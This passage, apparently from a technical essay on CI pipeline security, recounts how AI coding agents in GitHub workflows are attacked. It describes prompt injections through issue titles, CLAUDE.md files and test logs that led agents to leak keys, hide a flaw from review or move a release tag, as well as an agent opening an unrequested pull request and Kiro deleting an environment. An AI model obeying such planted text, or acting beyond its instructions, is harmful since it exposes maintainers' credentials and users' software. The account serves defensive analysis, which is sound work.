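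*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) described this attack on Claude Code Action. The action exchanges a GitHub identity token for one from Anthropic's server. This second token belongs to the Claude GitHub App, an integration that maintainers install, and can write to the repository's code, issues, pull requests and workflow files.

By default, the action was supposed to start only for users with write access to the repository. It also accepted any GitHub App, on the assumption that an administrator had installed it, but an App can open an issue in a public repository where nobody has installed it. RyotaK used an App to open an issue whose text resembled an error message followed by commands for fixing the error. Claude ran the commands, read the environment variables and wrote them into the issue. An attacker could then exchange the request credentials for the token with write access.

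Anthropic's repository for Claude Code Action had a similar workflow. An attacker could have used it to change the action and so reach every project that used the action. RyotaK reported the faulty permission check on January 12, 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later.

He also found that Anthropic's example workflow for issue triage let anyone start the agent and gave the job a token that could edit issues. The agent could leak this token through a public summary of its work. With this token, an attacker could wait for a maintainer to ask Claude for help in an issue, then edit the issue before Claude read it. Claude would treat the changed text as a request from a trusted user and could reveal the credentials needed to get the more powerful token. An outsider could get full access only by combining the two jobs.

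Anthropic turned off the public summary by default and made the action ignore issues and comments edited after the workflow starts. According to RyotaK, version 1.0.94 of the action contains the fixes. Attackers had already exploited a similar configuration in Cline's repository in February 2026.

A credential's expiry also does not undo what an attacker has already done with it, such as pushing a malicious commit. Nx's move to trusted publishing removed the stored npm token, but if an attacker could start the publishing workflow with altered code, a registry that checks only the repository and the workflow file would still accept the package. The attacker would have to publish during the run, instead of two days later from another machine.

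### What the later fixes left open

After RyotaK's reports, Anthropic removed credentials from the environment of processes that Claude Code starts. Microsoft then found that this kept the credentials from shell commands but not from the agent's file-reading tool. That tool ran inside Claude Code's own process and could read that process's environment, which still held the Anthropic key.

Microsoft tested the attack in a laboratory workflow with the shell protection turned on. The malicious prompt presented the task as a compliance review and told Claude to leave out the first characters of the key. Claude read the key and returned the shortened version, which GitHub's scanner did not recognise. An attacker could easily restore the missing characters. Depending on the workflow, the key could be sent out through routes such as an issue comment, a web request or the job log.

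Microsoft reported the flaw on April 29, 2026. On May 5, Anthropic released Claude Code 2.1.128, which blocks the file-reading tool from several sensitive system files. The key stayed in the agent's process, so the fix depends on every tool blocking access to it.

In August 2026, the security company Novee presented further attacks at the Black Hat conference. Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, reports that Novee found the flaws in repositories belonging to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in workflows with default configurations. An injected issue led Claude Code to run an attacker's code and expose GitHub and Anthropic credentials. Anthropic issued several patches for the flaw, which is tracked as CVE-2026-54316.

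Novee also got past Gemini CLI's restrictions on shell commands and its isolation of environment variables. The attack exposed credentials and could have led to malicious software releases. Google gave it the maximum severity score of 10 and changed which sources Gemini CLI trusts when it runs unattended.

The Codex attack used an AGENTS.md file that the agent could change during a workflow. An attacker's instructions in that file remained in effect when a later stage started the agent again. OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository and documented the file as untrusted input. Projects with a similar workflow still need to separate the stages in their own repositories.

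### What tidecal's job can reach

Tidecal's triage job is meant to use a model key and a repository token. Assuming that the agent and its shell run under the same user account, without further isolation, an outsider who controls the agent could reach the following:

| What the job can reach | Where it is | How long it is useful to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Model key | The agent's environment | Until it expires or the company revokes it |
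| Repository token | The job's environment or the git configuration | Until the job ends or the token expires |
| Internal test data | A store on the company's network | Indefinitely, once copied |
| Other saved credentials | Any file the runner's account can read | Until they expire or someone revokes them |

If the test data store accepts connections from any machine in the office, a job on the office runner can reach the data without a credential. The runner may also hold other saved credentials, such as a cloud login that an employee left on it. Reviewers would not find these by reading the workflow file, which does not list them.

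The job cannot request an identity token, and its runner is an office machine with no cloud metadata service. If the company moved the runner to a cloud account, it would also have to check which role the new machine has.

The publishing token is in a different workflow, so code in the triage job cannot read it directly. But the repository token can push branches, and the company has not yet protected its main branch, so an attacker could use the token to change the build script there. That push would not start the publishing workflow, because of GitHub's rule against workflows triggering one another. The next time a maintainer merged an unrelated change, however, the publishing workflow would run the altered script with the publishing token.

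## Why self-hosted runners widen the exposure

If tidecal's triage and publishing workflows run on the same office machine, code that an outsider introduced through an issue may still be running when the publishing job starts. That code could then read the publishing token.

This cannot happen on a GitHub-hosted runner, because GitHub destroys the machine after each job. A self-hosted runner may persist between jobs. The two kinds also differ in what network the machine is on and which other jobs share it.

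| Property | GitHub-hosted runner | Self-hosted runner with the default setup |
|---|---|---|
| Survives the job | No | Yes, with its files and background processes |
| Network | The platform's, unless the customer connects it to a private one | The owner's office, data centre or cloud account |
| Shared with other jobs | No | Yes, possibly with jobs from other repositories |

If the machine is reused after a job ends, that job can leave a background process running or replace a program that later jobs will use. Security researchers call this persistence. Even if a job from a fork's pull request has no secrets, a process it leaves behind can read the next job's secrets.

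The network matters because some internal services, such as tidecal's test data store or a cloud metadata service, may answer any machine that can connect to them.

Jobs that share a machine can be exposed to each other even while they are running. Some jobs pass secrets to programs on the command line, where other jobs on the machine can see them in the list of running processes. Docker runs programs in separate environments called containers, but a job that can control Docker can inspect the other containers and run commands in them. When an organisation registers a runner for all its repositories, the jobs that share it may belong to unrelated projects.

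### GitHub's runner-image repository, 2023

GitHub's hosted runners start from disk images that GitHub updates weekly. The source code for these images is in the public repository `actions/runner-images`. From February to July 2023, that repository had self-hosted runners that persisted after their jobs ended, and an outsider could run code on them. The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and described his attack in *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All*.

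On July 18, Khan opened a pull request that fixed a one-character typo. A maintainer merged it two days later, which made Khan a contributor. The repository used the default approval setting, which required a maintainer's permission to run workflows only for first-time contributors, so Khan's next pull request would run them without approval. Khan stresses that the people who accepted the typo fix did nothing wrong.

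On July 21, Khan submitted a pull request that rewrote the repository's linting workflow, which had run on a hosted machine. Since the `pull_request` trigger uses the contributor's version of the workflow file, he could change the line that selects the runner and send his job to the machines that built GitHub's images. There, his script installed another copy of GitHub's runner program and connected it to a private repository he controlled. He did not know the firewall rules, but he knew that a machine running GitHub Actions had to be able to reach GitHub. Six of these runners connected, and he could send them commands.

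Khan had timed the pull request to run shortly before the scheduled nightly build. While that build ran, he read its repository token from the git configuration. The token had write access, and he used it to delete the logs of his own workflow runs. He also obtained the administrator's credentials for vCenter, the VMware software that managed GitHub's internal cloud of macOS machines. He confirmed that the runner could reach vCenter's web interface but did not log in. The build workflows also used Azure credentials for the storage account that held finished builds.

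An attacker with the write token could also have changed the images' source code. The stolen token could have started a workflow in the repository that approved a pull request with an employee's token and then merged it. Khan thinks a subtle change would probably have gone unnoticed until the next weekly release. He showed that he could control the build machines and take their secrets, and he had good evidence that an attacker could have used them to reach GitHub's customers. But he did not test this route, and he did not know what further checks GitHub made before release or whether customers received the images built on these machines.

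Khan reported the flaw on July 22. GitHub made its first changes to the repository on July 25, and he removed his runners the next day, after five days of access. GitHub closed the report on November 14 and paid him $20,000. His account does not list everything GitHub changed. He mainly recommends requiring approval for every outside contributor, although he admits an attacker could still hide malicious code in a large pull request and persuade a maintainer to approve it.

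Khan and John Stawinski, his colleague at the security company Praetorian, then looked for the same weakness elsewhere. SecurityWeek reports that the method also worked against PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. According to Praetorian, it would have let them add code to PyTorch's main branch and upload malicious releases. Over the whole campaign, they submitted dozens of reports and earned more than $250,000 in bounties.

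### Rspack

Praetorian's *Compromising ByteDance's Rspack using GitHub Actions Vulnerabilities* describes two pwn requests against the repository of Rspack, a ByteDance tool that bundles JavaScript files for websites and had about 80,000 downloads a week at the time. Neither required an earlier contribution. An attacker could open a pull request and start a privileged workflow by writing a keyword in a comment.

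One workflow gave the contributor's code Rspack's npm publishing token and a repository token with write access. Praetorian took both. The attack did not depend on a self-hosted runner, because the credentials were available within the job itself.

The other workflow ran on a self-hosted runner that persisted between jobs. Praetorian's researchers used the workflow to install their own runner program on the machine, as Khan had done. They found several Docker containers running there, each handling other jobs from the Rspack repository. One job used a personal access token that the researchers could not steal through the pwn request alone. They triggered that job by posting a comment, then used Docker on the compromised runner to read the container's environment variables, including the token.

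The token's owner had administrative rights over the Rspack repository and entire GitHub organisations, so controlling the shared machine gave the researchers access to projects unrelated to the vulnerable workflow.

Rspack's maintainers removed the vulnerable workflows within an hour of the report. ByteDance replaced the secrets and found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws before Praetorian. The repository kept its self-hosted runners, so another flaw in a workflow could have had similar consequences.

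### GitHub's current rules

GitHub now advises that public repositories should "almost never" use self-hosted runners, but does not forbid it. The strongest technical support for this advice is a default described in GitHub's *Managing access to self-hosted runners using groups*. By default, only private repositories can use the runners in an organisation's runner group, though the owner can override this. Owners can also stop individual repositories from adding runners, but workflows in those repositories can still use the organisation's runners.

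Private repositories are safer because fewer people can submit code, but anyone with read access can usually fork the repository and open a pull request. An employee or contractor with read-only access could then run a job on the company's machine.

GitHub also warns that its approval rules for forks do not make self-hosted runners safe. Its documentation now describes Khan's first step, a harmless typo fix that removes the need for later approvals.

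Requiring a reviewer's approval before a job can access a secret has a similar limit. If an earlier job has left a malicious process on the runner, that process can wait for the approval and then read the secret.

For workflows that use `pull_request_target`, GitHub tells maintainers to restrict the runner's access to internal resources and never to reuse it between runs.

### Why teams still run their own machines

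The Manning textbook chapter *Self-hosted runners* gives several reasons to accept this extra work: full control of the environment, a place inside the company network, special hardware or software, and lower costs.

The cost argument for self-hosting is weak for many public projects, because GitHub gives them hosted runners for free. Private projects may save money by using machines they already own. GitHub cut its hosted prices by up to 39 percent on January 1, 2026, but it postponed a planned billing change for self-hosted runners.

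A test that needs a particular device has to run on a machine connected to that device. Similarly, a company that must keep certain data on its own systems cannot copy it to a hosted machine for testing.

Companies also commonly self-host runners to reach private services, including for agents. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports self-hosted runners* (2025) presents the feature as a way for the agent to use internal packages that are not on the public internet. A company can get similar access by connecting GitHub's larger hosted runners to a private network in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. GitHub then supplies the machine, but a compromised job can still reach whatever that network allows.

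### Single-use runners, isolated networks and runner groups

GitHub's *Requirements for self-hosted runner machines* explains that an owner can register a runner as "ephemeral", or single-use. GitHub then assigns it one job and removes it from the list of available runners. GitHub does not clean the machine, so the owner must wipe or replace it. Otherwise, a malicious process could still be there when the same machine registers again.

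The owner needs to register the runner as ephemeral as well as destroy its machine after each job, because GitHub might assign an ordinary runner another job while it is shutting down. The runner's own logs should go to external storage, or an investigator may have little to examine after the machine is gone.

A fresh machine for each job would have stopped Khan's main attack. His pull request would have run with a read-only token and no secrets, and his program would have disappeared before the nightly build began. His job could still have contacted internal services while it ran. Rspack would have lost its npm token even on a fresh machine, because the vulnerable job gave that token directly to the contributor's code.

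Single-use containers offer less protection than single-use machines if they share a host, as the containers on Rspack's runner did. Khan also says he and Stawinski found ways to exploit ephemeral runners managed by Actions Runner Controller (ARC), the system GitHub recommends for running them in clusters of containers. He gives no details, so it is unclear whether the fault lay in ARC or in how its users configured it.

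Network isolation limits what a job can reach while it runs. If the image-building machines had been unable to connect to vCenter, Khan could not have used the stolen password from them. But those machines built macOS images through vCenter, so cutting the connection would also have stopped the builds. The owner would have needed to run outside contributions on separate machines without that connection.

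A self-hosted runner cannot be completely isolated because it must connect to GitHub to receive jobs. Khan used that permitted connection to control his runners. A firewall can block connections to an attacker's server and to most internal addresses, but it cannot easily distinguish an attacker's use of GitHub from the project's.

Runner groups determine which repositories can use which machines. GitHub (2022) added the option to restrict a group to selected workflows, such as a deployment workflow at a fixed version. With that restriction, GitHub would have refused to send Khan's rewritten linting job to the image-building machines. Khan mentions this protection but calls it hard to configure.

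Groups do not help when an allowed workflow runs untrusted code. If Rspack's maintainers had put the vulnerable workflow on the list of allowed workflows, the attack would still have worked. They could have prevented the theft of the administrative token by giving that workflow a separate machine, so that its jobs never shared a runner with more privileged ones.

OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet*, independent guidance from a security nonprofit, recommends that public projects that insist on self-hosted runners require manual approval for every external contributor, use a new environment for each job and keep sensitive data off the machine.

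### An agent that tests its own branch

Suppose a stranger uses an issue to get tidecal's agent to add a malicious test to its branch. The agent runs the tests on the office machine before anyone reviews its work, and GitHub's fork rules do not apply because the branch is in the company's own repository.

If the company doesn't reset the office machine after the job, the test can leave a process running on it. The first job's repository token would expire, but the process could collect a new one from each later job. If the publishing workflow uses the same machine, the process could take the publishing token during the next release, even though the company kept that token out of the triage job.

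The test can immediately reach the internal data store over the network. If the runner also serves the company's other repositories, the process can wait for their credentials too. An issue about tide tables could then lead to the theft of a developer's cloud key from a private billing project.

To limit these risks, GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment* recommends single-use runners and tells owners to restrict the agent's access to the internal network and the public internet. Owners must set up these restrictions themselves because the agent's built-in firewall does not work on self-hosted runners and has to be switched off. For Copilot's code reviews, the only self-hosted runners GitHub supports are those managed by ARC, and it rules out others "for security reasons".

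Administrators can choose the Copilot cloud agent's runner for all their organization's repositories and lock that choice, according to GitHub's *Organization runner controls for Copilot cloud agent* (2026). Without the lock, GitHub says, a repository's setup file can select a different runner. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that, by default, a person must approve the workflows that start from Copilot's changes. However, the agent can run tests in its own environment before that approval.

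Tidecal could move its triage agent to a hosted runner and give it a small set of artificial test data. The publishing workflow could then run on a machine that never handles issues. If the agent needs the internal data, the company could use a fresh machine for each job and let it connect only to GitHub, the model service and a read-only copy of the necessary files. A malicious test could still copy those files into the agent's pull request, where anyone could read them.

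## Changes that take effect without an independent condition

A fresh machine for every job would stop a malicious test from affecting tidecal's next job, but the test would still run before anyone had looked at it. A change is unconditional if its author, or whoever steers its author, can meet every condition for it to take effect without anyone else. The malicious test is unconditional because a stranger steers the agent, the agent writes the test, and the same job runs it.

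Pipelines can run, merge or publish changes without an independent condition. Tidecal's triage job runs whatever its agent writes. If the company also turned on automatic merging, GitHub would merge a pull request as soon as it met the branch's requirements, however weak those were. The publishing workflow releases whatever a maintainer merges, without requiring a further decision.

Most projects set some condition before they merge or publish. It helps only if the person it should stop cannot make it pass.

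### Tests and names

Suppose tidecal merges its agent's pull requests whenever the tests pass. The agent can edit the tests as well as the code, so it can weaken or delete a test that its fix fails. An outsider with a fork can even replace the test command in the workflow file with one that always succeeds.

The company could instead run the main branch's copy of the tests on the new code. The author could then no longer edit the check, but the new code would run alongside the tests and might tamper with their result. The new code could also contain a flaw that no test covers.

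Some projects automatically merge pull requests from bots they trust, such as Dependabot. This check can identify the bot correctly and still let in untrusted code. Dependabot opens the pull request, but the dependency's publisher wrote the new version, and anyone who takes over the publisher's account can write the next one. Checking for the name of tidecal's own agent would be no better, because the agent's pull requests carry its name even when a stranger's issue determined their contents.

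Isbarov and colleagues tested a related check that starts the reviewing agent only for contributors on a trusted list. It blocked all nine of their pull request attacks, because none came from a contributor on the list. It also blocked one of five ordinary review tasks. The researchers note that the check does not protect against a harmful instruction file already merged.

### An AI reviewer as the gate

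Some projects let an AI agent review contributions, and its approval can decide what they merge. Isbarov and colleagues tested whether a contributor could control such an agent's verdict. Their pull request added a module that protects a website's forms by checking a secret token. The module compared tokens with Python's ordinary equality operator, which can take slightly longer when more of the leading characters are correct. An attacker who timed many attempts might work out the token piece by piece. A comment above the faulty line wrongly described the comparison as taking constant time.

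In the baseline run, which had no instruction file, Claude flagged the token comparison. The researchers then added a CLAUDE.md file with a "Scope Restrictions" section, which instructed the reviewer not to flag comparison operators in security modules on the grounds that a separate security team reviewed those. With this file in place, Claude reported only problems unrelated to security and described the token comparison as appropriate. The workflow encouraged this, since Anthropic's action instructs the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md.

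All nine models tested except Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 followed such a file. A fake audit notice in the pull request's description was enough to fool GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash.

This attack works without shell access or credential theft, so restricting the agent's tools does not prevent it. The researchers also tried letting the agent comment but not merge. It still posted misleading reviews, and a maintainer who relied on one could merge the flaw by hand.

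A contributor can also mislead a reviewer without giving it any instructions. In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers against an attacker who already has contributor access and writes both the code and its description. They reversed 150 real security fixes, which restored the original vulnerabilities. They then had language models present each reversal in 15 misleading ways, producing 2,250 pull requests. One pull request, described as "API normalization", replaced a safe way of starting another program with one that lets an attacker add shell commands.

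The researchers first gave all 2,250 changes to two smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, and kept the 1,062 (about 47 percent) that at least one of them approved. Changes got through most often when their descriptions claimed earlier approval, a bug fix or a favourable expert assessment. The two models caught most of the changes presented as tidying up.

Eight agents then reviewed the remaining pull requests, with a prompt that did not mention security. Melo and colleagues measured how often an agent rejected a change and identified the vulnerability as the reason. For two kinds of injection flaw, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did so more than 80 percent of the time. For use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, they did so 30 and 20 percent of the time, respectively.

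These figures are not approval rates, because an agent may reject a change for another reason. The selection also made the test harder than ordinary review, and prompting for a security check might have produced better results. Even so, a contributor who controls the description can influence the verdict, and can revise a rejected description and try again.

### A release tag moved to unreviewed code

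A change can reach users without entering the main branch. Projects usually mark a release with a tag, a name such as v1.0.0 that points to one revision of the code. Anyone who can move the tag can change what people get when they ask for that version.

Isbarov and colleagues tried this on a workflow in which Claude repairs failing tests. When a test run fails, the workflow gives Claude the raw log, and a command tells it to carry out any deployment steps the log mentions. The researchers submitted a pull request with a new test whose error message contained such steps, including moving the v1.0.0 tag to the latest revision.

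In all five runs from the repository owner's account, Claude wrote the method that the test required, with the same unsafe comparison as in the review experiment. It then moved the v1.0.0 tag to this unreviewed revision. Users who had chosen v1.0.0 to avoid unexpected changes would have received the new code. As in the Nx attack, protecting the main branch would not have prevented this.

The repair job never started when the attack came from an outsider's fork, because the workflow checks a field that GitHub leaves empty for forks. The attack requires someone who can push to the repository, so Isbarov and colleagues left it out of their main results.

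That requirement would protect tidecal less, because its agent can push branches and a stranger can steer the agent. Suppose the company gave the agent a personal access token, so that its pull requests started the test workflow, and then added a repair job like this one. The agent's pull requests would pass the check that stopped the fork, because they would come from the company's own repository.

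### Harm without an attacker

An agent's own mistakes also take effect if no approval is required. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that opened a pull request on a public GitHub repository, although its instructions were to post results only to Slack.

In a disputed case from December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, let the company's coding agent Kiro change a system that customers use, according to the Financial Times. The newspaper reported that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the service was down for 13 hours. Its account, summarised in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, came from four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* quotes a senior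 AWS employee who told the newspaper about two such outages, saying that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon confirms the December interruption but blames user error. It says that someone had misconfigured a role, which sets what its holder may do, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company calls the report of a second event "entirely false".

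The public evidence is not enough to determine how much Kiro was to blame. On either account, whoever or whatever made the change had sufficient access and did not need another person's approval. Amazon's later safeguards include mandatory peer review for access to production systems, a requirement that an engineer and an agent cannot meet by themselves.

### The case for automatic updates

Requiring a person's approval for every change also creates security risks. Most software depends on packages that other people maintain, and a project remains exposed to a known flaw in one of them until it installs the fix. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, review earlier research on how slowly projects install fixes. Many developers do not know about security advisories or are reluctant to act on them, and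 projects leave many of Dependabot's security updates unmerged. Outdated dependencies are associated with higher security risk. Mirhosseini and Parnin found in 2017 that projects with automated pull requests updated their dependencies 1.6 times as often as projects without notification tools, even though they merged only about a third of those pull requests.

There are also too many pull requests for reviewers to read them all carefully. *Reducing Alert Fatigue via AI-Assisted Negotiation* (2025) reports that Dependabot opened over 75 million pull requests in 2022. Each routine update that reviewers read leaves them less time for riskier changes.

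Review may add little to a small dependency update, because the pull request often shows only a new version number and some checksums, while the changed code is in someone else's package. If a maintainer approves the update after a glance, merging it automatically once the tests pass would involve about as much checking and deliver the fix sooner.

Data from Galaxy, a platform for scientific computing, give this argument some support. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) compares 4,544 pull requests that had a requested reviewer with 45,226 that did not. The project merged 86.8 percent of the first group and 86.3 percent of the second, but the median time to merge was 0.64 days for the first group and 0.28 days for the second. Review may still be useful, because contributors may request reviewers mainly for difficult changes, and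 a reviewer may improve a change without rejecting it.

### Automatic merging and the Axios attack

The argument for automatic updates depends on the new version being safer than the old one. An attacker who takes over a package can publish a malicious version, and projects that update automatically will install it before anyone notices. Tanaka and colleagues cite a 2023 study by He and colleagues, who found that 56.2 percent of the update schedules in Dependabot configurations were daily. Third-party automation, such as a workflow written for the purpose, merged 8.17 percent of Dependabot's pull requests. That figure excludes GitHub's own automatic merging, so the total share merged automatically may be higher.

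Merging also gives the new version more access, because GitHub's restrictions on Dependabot's pull requests no longer apply. The project's ordinary jobs, including those that hold publishing tokens, then install the new version.

In March 2026, an attacker took over the account of a maintainer of Axios, a widely used JavaScript library, and published malicious versions to npm. *Dependency cooldowns*, an article on limiting such attacks, reports that the attacker added a hidden dependency that installed malware, and that the attacker compromised both of the library's release lines within 39 minutes.

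OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports that on March 31, a GitHub Actions workflow for signing the company's macOS applications downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios. The workflow had access to the signing certificate, which assures users that an application comes from OpenAI. The company concluded that the malware had probably not stolen the certificate, partly because of the order in which the job's steps ran. It replaced the certificate anyway, and Mac users had to update their applications.

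OpenAI gave two causes: the workflow referred to an action by a floating tag, which the action's publisher can move to different code, and it set no minimum age for new packages. The malicious version could therefore run in a privileged job without a pull request in OpenAI's repository, so reviewers had no chance to reject it.

Checking the publisher's identity would not have caught the attack either. Adventures in Nodeland, a newsletter about JavaScript, notes that even a signed release would have carried the maintainer's identity, because the attacker was acting as the maintainer.

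### Waiting periods for new versions

A waiting period, or cooldown, keeps a project from installing a package version until it has been public for a set time. During that time, security companies or other users may discover that the version is malicious, and the registry can remove it. An attacker who controls the publisher's account cannot shorten the wait, so the condition is independent of the publisher, provided that the registry records the release date correctly and someone is looking for malware.

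Recent attacks were short enough for even a one-day wait to help. Datadog Security Labs reports that the malicious Axios versions were public for about three hours before anyone discovered them, slightly less time than the infected Nx packages. In March 2026, attackers also published malicious versions of the Python library LiteLLM, which were gone within hours.

OpenAI's later experience also supports waiting periods. After the Axios attack, the company began setting a minimum package age on its machines. In May 2026, malware in a package from TanStack, another common JavaScript library, infected two employees' devices that did not yet have the setting. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the setting would have prevented the download. The attackers took some credentials from internal code repositories, and OpenAI had to replace its signing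 certificates again.

Most of the common tools now offer such a setting. GitHub added one to Dependabot in July 2025, and Willison (2026) lists seven package managers that introduced or extended one between September 2025 and February 2026. In October 2026, GitHub announced a firewall that can block new npm packages across a whole company. Help Net Security's *GitHub’s npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install* reports that the firewall reads release dates from package metadata and lets customers choose the delay.

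Tanaka and colleagues examined 1,462 popular repositories that use Dependabot and found that only 135, about 9 percent, had set its waiting period by the end of April 2026. None of the 135 had dropped it completely. The most common delay was seven days. Adoption grew fastest in March and April, possibly in part because of the Axios attack. Of the 75 projects that gave security as their only reason, 43 were responding to a warning from a scanning tool.

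The table compares three ways of handling an update.

| Policy | Malicious new version | Fix for a known flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Merge as soon as the tests pass | Enters on the day of release | Arrives on the day of release |
| Merge after seven days | Enters only if it is still available after seven days | Arrives a week later, unless the project exempts it |
| Wait for a person | Enters if the person approves it before someone discovers the malware | Arrives when someone has time, or never |

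A seven-day delay does little harm if an update only adds a feature, but if it fixes a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, the delay leaves the project exposed for another week. Projects can reduce this exposure by exempting urgent fixes, but the exemption also needs an independent condition, one that the publisher of the update doesn't control. Dependabot lets a project set a shorter delay for patch releases, the smallest kind of update, though fewer than 10 percent of the configurations that Tanaka and colleagues examined used any such setting. The publisher chooses the version number, so an attacker could label a malicious release a patch to shorten the wait. An exemption for fixes that an outside security team has confirmed would be harder to abuse.

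*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that cooldowns depend on other people. Those who install a new version at once serve as unpaid testers, and their infections warn everyone who waited. If everybody waited seven days, the malware might go unnoticed for seven days. This would be a serious problem if only victims found malicious packages. Tanaka and colleagues point out that the delay also gives automatic detection tools time to work, and those tools can examine a package that nobody has installed. It is unclear how many attacks they would catch without any victims.

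Waiting also fails against an attack that changes an existing version. In March 2026, attackers forced altered code into many versions of Trivy, a security scanner. A rule that checks only when a version first appeared could accept such code, or a release tag that an agent had moved. To guard against this, a workflow can refer to an action by its commit hash, an identifier that depends on the exact contents and cannot be moved to different code.

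A Dependabot setting controls only the pull requests that Dependabot opens. Tanaka and colleagues cite research showing that most projects declare their dependencies as a range of acceptable versions, which lets a package manager pick up a new release automatically. Tidecal would therefore also need either a minimum release age in its package manager or a file that fixes the exact version of every dependency.

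With those settings, the company could let routine updates merge after seven days if the tests pass, and have a maintainer look at urgent fixes immediately. Malware that stayed hidden for more than a week would still enter the main branch. The next publishing job would install it on a machine that holds tidecal's publishing token.

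## What a merge gate controls and what it comes too late for

Tidecal's company could keep a malicious update from merging automatically by requiring a maintainer to approve every change to the main branch. The rule would also cover the agent's pull requests, so nothing the agent writes could merge without approval. That wouldn't be enough to make the agent safe, because the rule doesn't control what the agent does before a merge.

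The most familiar merge gate, or condition for entering a protected branch, is a required review, in which one or more people with write access must approve the pull request. GitHub does not let authors approve their own pull requests. A project can also name people or teams as code owners of particular files and require one of them to approve any change to those files. Tidecal could make its release engineer the code owner of the workflow files, so that approval from a colleague who knows only the tide tables would not be enough to merge a change to the publishing job.

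Two pull requests can each pass the required checks and still fail together, for example if one renames a function that the other calls. A merge queue deals with this by combining each approved pull request with the current branch and the changes ahead of it in the queue. GitHub then runs the required checks on the combination, but the queue does not add another reviewer.

Approval to merge is different from approval to run a job and approval to release, although the same maintainer may give all three.

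| Approval | What waits for it | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| To run a job | The start of the job | Anything the job does once it has started |
| To merge | Entry into the protected branch | Harm from jobs that ran before the merge |
| To release | The publishing job and its secrets | Publication from another machine with a stolen token |

The argument that an agent is safe because nothing merges without approval depends on three premises:

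1. Harm occurs only after a merge.
2. Neither the agent nor an attacker can satisfy or bypass the merge gate.
3. What the reviewer approved is what takes effect.

### Jobs that run before a merge

Tidecal's triage job can leak its model key and the internal test data before there is a pull request to approve. This kind of exposure is common. Wang and colleagues judged 496 workflows exploitable by an attacker who could not change protected branches, workflow files, repository settings or secrets, so their count already assumes that the merge gate holds.

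Criminals also steal credentials before a merge. Google reports that a group it calls UNC6780 sold stolen credentials or shared them with ransomware and extortion gangs. In some incidents, the attackers had abused `pull_request_target` to obtain a repository's secrets and write permissions. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026) warned on March 1, 2026, of an autonomous campaign called hackerbot-claw, which scanned public repositories for insecure workflows and used them to run code and steal credentials.

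An attacker who already has write access doesn't need a pull request, because pushing a new branch can start a workflow. Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) describes attackers who used stolen tokens from more than 850 accounts to create over 13,500 branches. Each branch had a workflow that printed the repository's secrets in its log, encoded to get past GitHub's masking. The attackers then downloaded the log and deleted the run.

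Requiring approval before workflows run stopped this attack in public repositories. Since July 28, 2026, GitHub has held potentially malicious runs there until a collaborator approves them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens*, every public run that the security company Wiz examined was still waiting for approval. The hold does not cover private repositories or GitHub Enterprise Server, and Wiz found that the workflows ran there.

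A project can keep workflows on newly created branches from reading some secrets by storing those secrets in an environment that accepts jobs only from protected branches. This restriction would not have helped Cline, whose release job ran on the main branch.

### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding agent with about five million installs. In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of its command-line tool, although no unauthorised commit had entered its main branch. Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026) gives Cline's account, and *Clinejection* gives that of Adnan Khan, who had discovered the underlying flaw. The two accounts agree on how an outsider could have obtained the publishing credentials.

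The weakness began on December 21, 2025, when Cline added a workflow in which Claude triaged new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it by opening an issue. The workflow inserted the issue's title into Claude's prompt and gave Claude a shell. Khan tested this in a copy of the repository, using a title that imitated an error message and included an instruction to install a helper package. Claude installed the package in every attempt, and its install script ran before Claude could inspect it.

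The package's address contained the name of Cline's repository, but the code could come from a fork. GitHub makes a fork's commits available under the original repository's address, so a commit can appear to belong to a project whose maintainers have never accepted it. Security researchers call such a commit an imposter commit.

The triage job had few permissions. Its repository token could read the code and edit issues, and the only other secret directly exposed was an Anthropic key. But the job ran on the default branch, so it shared a cache with the nightly release job. A cache stores files, such as downloaded dependencies, so later jobs do not have to fetch them again. In cache poisoning, an attacker stores altered files in the cache for another job to load.

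GitHub does not let a job overwrite an existing cache entry, but it deletes the least recently used entries when a repository's cache grows beyond its limit, normally 10 GB. An attacker in the triage job could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine entries, then store altered ones under the same names. Khan explains that GitHub used to delete excess entries only every 24 hours. In November 2025, it began deleting them immediately, so an attacker could replace the entries within a single job.

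Cline's nightly release job loaded its dependencies from this cache at about 2 a.m. UTC. Altered dependencies would have had access to the tokens for publishing to npm and to two editor extension marketplaces, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX. Cline's production release workflow did not use the cache, and Cline told Khan that production releases also required a maintainer's approval.

That approval did not protect against a stolen nightly token. The extension marketplaces tied each token to the publisher, and nightly and production versions had the same publisher. On npm, both versions belonged to the same package. An attacker with the nightly tokens could therefore publish a production version from another machine, without starting the workflow that required approval.

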